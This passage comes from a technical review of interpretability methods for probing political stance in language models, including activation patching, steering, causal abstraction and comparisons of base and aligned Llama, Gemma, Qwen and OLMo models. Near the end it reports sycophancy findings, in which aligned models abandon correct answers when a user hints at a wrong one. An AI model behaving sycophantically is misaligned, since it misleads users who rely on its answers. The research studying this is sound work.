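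A pronoun feature is much easier to recognise than a stance feature, though. Someone reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature for "unborn" would have to guess whether it represents a subject, a position or a word. The biographies also had no matched partners, so Marks and colleagues found this circuit by zeroing features instead of swapping them, which has the usual problems of ablation. The last step, retraining the classifier, can't help explain an existing model's answers because it changes the model being explained.

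### Grammar and agreement with political statements

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, applied patching to political questions. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice websites, such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry", and rewrote each in six ways. Two of the rewrites reverse the meaning, one by adding "not" and the other by using an opposite such as "unable". The other four keep the meaning, for example by switching between active and passive voice or by beginning with "It is the vaccination certificate that...".

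Two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (4 and 14 billion) rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Huang and colleagues sampled 30 ratings per prompt and counted a flip when a model leaned clearly on both versions of a statement but the two leanings were inconsistent given what the versions meant. Flip rates ranged across rewrites from 3.5% to 27.0% in the smaller Gemma and from 0% to 14.3% in the larger Qwen. The larger models flipped less, but they also gave clear ratings less often. In the smaller Gemma, rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved a rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with more than 2 points between different statements.

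They then copied activations from the run on the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they patched either the full output (the residual stream at that point) or only what the attention heads or the MLP had added. They measured how much each patch closed the gap between the two distributions of ratings. Patching the full output in the middle and late layers restored the original ratings best, while patching only the attention or MLP contribution did much less. The pattern was similar for all the rewrites.

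Patching the late layers succeeds largely by construction, because the model computes the rating only from the last token's residual stream after the final layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing that whole activation must reproduce the other prompt's output exactly. The layer where restoration begins is more informative, because it shows when the information has reached the last token. The similarity between rewrites is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since every difference must pass through the same final activation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they located places where a patch is sufficient, not where the sensitivity to wording begins.

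Patching the full output copies everything in the activation, including subject, style and position, so it can't show which of these changed the rating. Finding out would require patching individual features at the layers where restoration begins.

Rating agreement with a statement differs from classifying its stance. A classifier should label the vaccination statement "in favour" whatever the model's own position. A feature for the statement's side might be enough for that, but to rate its agreement, the model has to combine that feature with information about its own position.

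This limits what researchers can learn from the negated pairs. Adding "not" reverses which side the statement takes, but presumably leaves the model's own position unchanged. A feature for the model's position would have the same value in both runs, so patching it would do nothing, as with the pregnancy feature in a pair about abortion. To find that feature, a researcher has to keep the statement fixed and vary something that changes the model's position, such as an assigned persona.

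Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave a model the same multiple-choice knowledge questions under different personas, swapped activations between the runs and identified eight attention heads with a large effect on the output. Their questions had correct answers, so these heads may not affect answers to opinion questions, but the same design would work for questions about abortion.

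### Two mediators at once

A user's stated view might change the model's own position or only the reply it gives to suit the user. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where they asked whether a model declines to answer because it lacks confidence or because it applies a stricter rule about when to answer.

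Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They computed a steering direction from 25 questions that the model answered with high confidence and 25 that it answered with low confidence, then applied it at several strengths while the model answered 500 other questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

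They split this effect with a regression:

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

X is the steering strength. M₁ measures how far steering moves the model's confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and M₂ measures how much it changes the abstention rate at a given level of confidence. The effects of steering on the mediators M₁ and M₂ are a₁ and a₂, the indirect effects are a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and the direct effect is c′.

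| Path | Effect on log-odds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | 100% |

Kumaran and colleagues report that the two mediators account for 93.3% of the effect. By the same measure, the direct effect accounts for another 39%. The three paths add up to −1.09, which is larger in size than the total effect, because paths in a regression on log-odds need not sum to the total. Their relative sizes still show that confidence is about two and a half times as important as the decision rule.

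A more serious problem is that the confidence mediator is very close to the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues calculate confidence from the probabilities of the five options, and the model always picks the most probable one. It therefore abstains exactly when the fifth option, abstaining, is more probable than each of the other four, and M₁ measures how far steering moved that comparison. The equivalent in a political study would be showing that a change in the answer margin explains a change in the answer. The steering result doesn't depend on the regression and is good evidence that the direction affects abstention.

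The researchers also measured the mediators rather than setting them, so their interpretation requires that nothing else influences both a mediator and the outcome. If steering also changed how cautious the model was, for example, and caution affected both confidence and abstention, the regression estimate for confidence could include caution's effect on abstention.

A political version could avoid both problems by patching two internal features, one for the model's position and one for the asker's view. Suppose the asker feature is in an earlier layer, and copying its value from the other prompt moves the margin by −1.0. The researcher then repeats the patch while holding the position feature at its old value. If the effect shrinks to −0.1, the asker's view acts mainly by changing the position feature. If the effect is still −0.9, the model is adapting its reply to the asker without much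 change in that feature.

Setting the features directly removes the confounding in the regression but doesn't guarantee that each feature represents only one thing. If a dictionary feature mixes the asker's party with the model's position, copying it transfers both. An effect can also look small because later components compensate for the patch, as they can after an ablation.

### Patches that activate unused pathways

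Copying a whole activation transfers only values the model computed, but copying along a single direction can create values the model never computes. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it is always x. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

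The inputs 1 and 3 give the internal values (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Patching the third number, which actually carries the input to the output, would have had the same effect, but this patch left that number unchanged. Instead, it used variation in the first number, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant.

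Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the earlier task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the average preference is gone.

| Patch | In layer 8's MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
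|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference, but patching only the trained direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't affect later components was removed. If the direction were genuine, removing that part would have made no difference. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because they compress their activations into fewer dimensions before adding them to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this step discards at least three quarters of the dimensions.

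*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Either way, the practical consequence for a political study is much the same, since the unpatched MLP contributes little to the answer.

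Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why trained directions so often beat the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the answer margin. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length one has the effect

e(d) ≈ (d·w)(d·Δ)

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the answer back. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1, the direction halfway between them has an effect of 1.21, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. With w = (0, 1), the whole patch does nothing and the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the dormant pathway again.

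Training for the largest possible effect favours such in-between directions. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a direction trained this way at a point just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

A researcher who trains a direction to reverse answers about abortion should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole activation. If the direction moves the margin by −3.0 and the whole activation moves it by −2.0, the extra −1.0 is not evidence of a purer stance feature. Probe directions and dictionary features are less prone to this problem because their training doesn't reward changing the answer, although picking the strongest of thousands could reintroduce some of it.

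### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements a simple algorithm, such as "read the asker's view, compare it with the statement, then agree or disagree", and not only whether a feature affects the answer. They need an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two runs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

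The result depends on how flexible the map is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, such maps scored almost perfectly even on untrained networks with random weights. A high score with a very flexible map would therefore be weak evidence that a model has a variable for the asker's politics.

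Restricting the map to linear functions, as single directions do, avoids this result but could miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained on artificial tasks. A linear map is thus a reasonable starting point for political features. A useful control is to fit the same map to a copy of the model with random weights. If the political algorithm fits that copy equally well, the score reflects the map's flexibility rather than anything the model learned about politics.

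## Comparing a model before and after alignment training

An earlier version of the same model is a more informative comparison than a copy with random weights, because the earlier and later versions have both learned about politics but may use that knowledge differently. A direction may influence the text in one version but not the other, even if a probe can predict party from both.

Researchers usually compare a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, with the chat model a developer makes from it. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example conversations. Llama 3.1 then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Alignment training* here means all such steps. The base and chat models have the same architecture, so a researcher can add the same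 direction to each, which wasn't possible in Kabir's comparison of Gemma and Llama.

### Narrower scores and silent features

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the 84 prompts to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and projected their layer 18 activations onto the partisan direction.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
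| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The base model's highest score was for "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", which it completed in the voice of that conservative think tank. Its lowest was for the American Civil Liberties Union, which it wrote about as "we". The aligned model described both organisations from outside and listed their positions. The Heritage prompt accounts for a lot of the base model's range, but without it the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the aligned model's.

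Tam also followed five features with recognisable political content, including the abortion-and-guns feature. All five were zero on every prompt in the aligned model, but they were rarely active in the base model either. Tam lists seven base-model activations out of a possible 420 (five features on 84 prompts). This dictionary can't distinguish a feature that has switched off from one that has only weakened, although Tam stresses that the aligned model's values were exactly zero and not just lower. It keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that weakened slightly and fell from 60th to 65th place would also read zero.

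The probe and the dictionary both come from the aligned model. Tam therefore warns against treating the base model's scores as partisan in themselves, and says that interpreting them properly would require a probe trained on the base model.

The prompt format may also have narrowed the range of scores. In the second study, the aligned model answered "Medicare for All would" with a new sentence, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". In Tam's first study, the same model continued the sentence. This suggests that the second study used the chat format, in which every prompt ends with the same marker. If Tam read the aligned model's activations at that marker and the base model's at the last word of the prompt, the aligned scores would be more alike for reasons unrelated to political neutrality. Running both versions of the model in both formats would test this.

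### The same push in both versions

Tam tested whether the two versions respond differently to the same features by steering both at layer 18 with five features and the probe direction. Tam applied each of these six directions at five strengths (−6, −3, 0, 3 and 6) on 12 prompts, which gave 360 texts per version. The table shows how much steering at strength 6 changed the partisan score.

| Direction | Type | Change in score |
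|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | Comparison | +12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | Policy | +1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | Policy | −1.28 |
| Formal prose | Register | +0.44 |
| Energy, taxes and spending | Register | +1.29 |
| Institutional voice | Register | −1.16 |

The scores changed by the same amounts in both versions, but the text differed. With the anti-Biden feature at strength 6, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the aligned model gave a neutral description of their aims. Neither version's advice on cooking a steak changed. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but "severs" the causal pathway from it to the text.

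The examples are less clear when set beside the base model's text without steering:

| Prompt and feature | Base model, unsteered | Base model, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity programmes, anti-Biden | "not only a good idea, they are the law" | "a joke" |
| Diversity programmes, progressive | "not only a good idea, they are the law" | "not only a moral imperative, but also a strategic necessity" |
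| Abortion access, progressive | "a right, not a privilege" | "a right, not a privilege", then criticism of a ban on federal funding |

Only the first row shows a reversal. In the other two, the base model's answers were already on the progressive side, and steering at most made the argument stronger or more specific.

### Is the pathway severed?

The equal score changes say nothing about how either version processes the push. Adding αd to an activation h changes its score to

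(h + αd)·ω = h·ω + α(d·ω)

The change in the projection, α(d·ω), depends only on the direction, the probe and the strength, so it would be the same in a model with random weights. Tam notes this, but also cites the equal changes as evidence that the aligned model's representations still move in response to steering. To find out whether the effect of steering persists through the model, a researcher would have to measure the projection at later layers.

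The policy features are also a weak test of the partisan direction. At the same strength, they moved the score only about an eighth as far as the probe direction did, and two of the register features moved it nearly as far as they did. (These figures don't fit neatly with Tam's earlier scores. The formal-prose feature changes the score by 0.073 per unit here, while its reported alignment is 0.027, so only comparisons within the table are safe.)

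Tam steered the aligned model along the probe direction, which is the most relevant condition, but reports only the score changes. All the published text comes from steering the two policy features at strength 6. In the first study, a push of roughly 5 units along the probe direction reversed the aligned model's position on Medicare for All, so 6 units should be enough to do the same. If it did, the pathway from the partisan direction to the text remains in the aligned model; otherwise the two studies conflict, and the difference in prompt format would be the first thing to check.

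Other evidence suggests that political features can still influence this aligned model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a shared feature dictionary on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with some features reserved for each model. One of Llama's represented American exceptionalism, and one of Qwen's represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They steered each feature over a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the replies for ideology and coherence. Llama's default reply was balanced, but stronger steering with the exceptionalism feature steadily increased its claims of American superiority while the text stayed coherent.

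Jiralerspong and Bricken's result counts against Tam's description of the aligned model's resistance as universal. So does one of Tam's own examples, in which the progressive feature added a reference to "historical and systemic barriers" to the aligned model's description of diversity programmes. Tam calls this a subtle change of framing. Jiralerspong and Bricken's result doesn't show that Tam's policy features would work at higher strengths, because they looked for features with strong effects, and American exceptionalism isn't the same as a left–right position.

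Tam is more cautious in the discussion than the word "severs" suggests, writing that the partisan structure isn't dormant and citing the first study's reversals as proof that a researcher can still activate it. On the published evidence, the aligned model resists moderate steering along two policy features, but there is no good reason to think it has lost the pathway altogether.

### Severed, weakened or outweighed

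An aligned model could stay balanced for at least three reasons. The feature might have lost its effect on the text, or kept a smaller one. It might also have its full effect but lose out to a strong tendency to write balanced replies. Suppose the log-odds of a partisan reply, as opposed to a balanced one, are

a + sα

where a is the model's starting tendency, α is the steering strength and s is its sensitivity to steering. The table gives the share of partisan replies at four strengths in an invented example.

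| Model | a | s | α = 0 | α = 6 | α = 12 | α = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | >99.9% |
| Aligned, severed | −6 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Aligned, weakened | −6 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Aligned, outweighed | −6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |

At strength 6, the three aligned models look almost the same. Even the outweighed model, which is exactly as sensitive as the base model, would more often than not give no partisan replies to 12 prompts. Its replies start to change only at higher strengths, as expected if a small push leaves the text balanced and a larger one reverses it.

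A researcher can separate the three cases by measuring the slope s in both versions with a *dose-response* experiment, which varies the strength in small steps and records a graded outcome such as the answer margin. The margin should stay flat in a severed model, rise more slowly than the base model's in a weakened one, and rise as fast as the base model's in an outweighed one.

### Making the two curves comparable

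*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) also compared base and aligned versions of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but on a non-political direction, one for explaining by analogy. The aligned Gemma 2 models did best at strength 1.0 and got worse from 1.5 upwards, while the aligned Qwen 2.5 models were still improving at 2.0, the highest strength tested. A study that tested only one strength could therefore have ranked either family higher, depending on the strength it used.

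Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in every base model but has little effect in some of them. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for its analogy, fluency and relevance to the question, and Xu took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The best score from steering was 1.36 in the base version of Gemma 2 9B and 3.90 in the aligned version. For Llama, it was 2.35 in the base version and 3.12 in the aligned version.

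The Gemma comparison is hard to interpret because its base models scored only about 1.2 for relevance whatever Xu did. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings a lot of weight, so even a perfect, fluently written analogy would have scored no more than 2.4. The same problem arises in political studies, since a base model may continue a question about abortion instead of answering it. It is safer to compare each version with its own unsteered text and to use sentences that both versions can complete.

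Xu also measured how much steering changed the probabilities of the next token, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.094 in the aligned version and at most 0.018 in the base version. This measure could reveal effects too small to change the text, but it doesn't show which way the probabilities changed. Low values can also be ambiguous. Xu takes them as a sign that the steering direction does nothing in the base Gemma models, but takes a value of 0.004 in an aligned Qwen model as a sign that the model already uses that direction.

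The strengths also need a common scale. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user suggests it. For each of five aligned models, they chose the strength that undid the most such errors while preserving at least 90% of correct answers. This strength was 0.1 for Llama and 8 for Gemma. For a partisan direction, a researcher could measure strength in units of the gap between Republican and Democratic texts, calculated separately for each version.

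Using a direction from only one version is also risky, because alignment training may create or replace directions. Gupta and colleagues gave both versions identical prompts and learned a direction from each. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave in to a hint 11 times, and the aligned version did so about 5,950 times. In the four model families where the base model rarely gave in, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10.

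Alignment training leaves other directions much more intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements was similar in the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and worked in both. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two versions. The aligned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the aligned one. A partisan direction could behave like either of these.

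A political dose-response experiment should therefore learn a partisan direction from each version, using the same texts, and test both directions in both versions. The same goes for Tam's policy features, with the usual random directions and subject features as controls. Besides the answer margin, the researcher should record the share of balanced replies and have raters judge slant and coherence without knowing which version or steering strength produced each reply. If the aligned model's answers shifted with its own direction but not with the base model's, alignment training would have moved the pathway rather than removed it.

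### When political preferences appear in training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that six of seven base models were close to neutral on international politics, and that preferences grew in those six families after further training. Tam's comparison suggests almost the reverse, that base models are partisan and alignment training makes them neutral. Bladon and Bent gave the base and chat versions of each model descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Each country appeared in both roles and both positions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-odds of favouring China over another country rose from −0.15 in the base version to +2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1) in the chat version.

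Both results can be true. Tam's base model leaned left on some prompts and right on others, so its average was unremarkable. Bladon and Bent forced a choice between two countries, so the chat models couldn't give the balanced reply that Tam's aligned model preferred. They also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that such questions don't reveal. Their study measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether alignment training created new internal features in Qwen or gave existing ones more influence.

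A political lean could enter at this stage through the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents used to train OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data. Political documents were a small minority in all three, and these ratios don't establish an effect on the model.

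Model size may also matter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a political compass test in the roles of 200,000 invented people. A smaller Qwen 2.5 model's answers covered 13.95% of the compass, while the 72-billion-parameter version's covered 36.70%. A larger model that can express more positions might respond to a political direction differently from Llama 3.1 8B.

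Comparing only the first and last versions also can't show which training step caused the difference. Gupta and colleagues measured the steps separately in OLMo 2 7B. The share of known answers that the model gave up after a hint rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and the direction learned at that point already had a similarity of 0.83 with the final one. Other biases can keep growing after SFT. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a general measure of bias in OLMo 3 7B rose from 35.8% after SFT to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The OLMo developers release a version of the model from each stage, so a researcher could run the dose-response experiment on each one to see at which stage, if any, a political direction loses its influence on the text.
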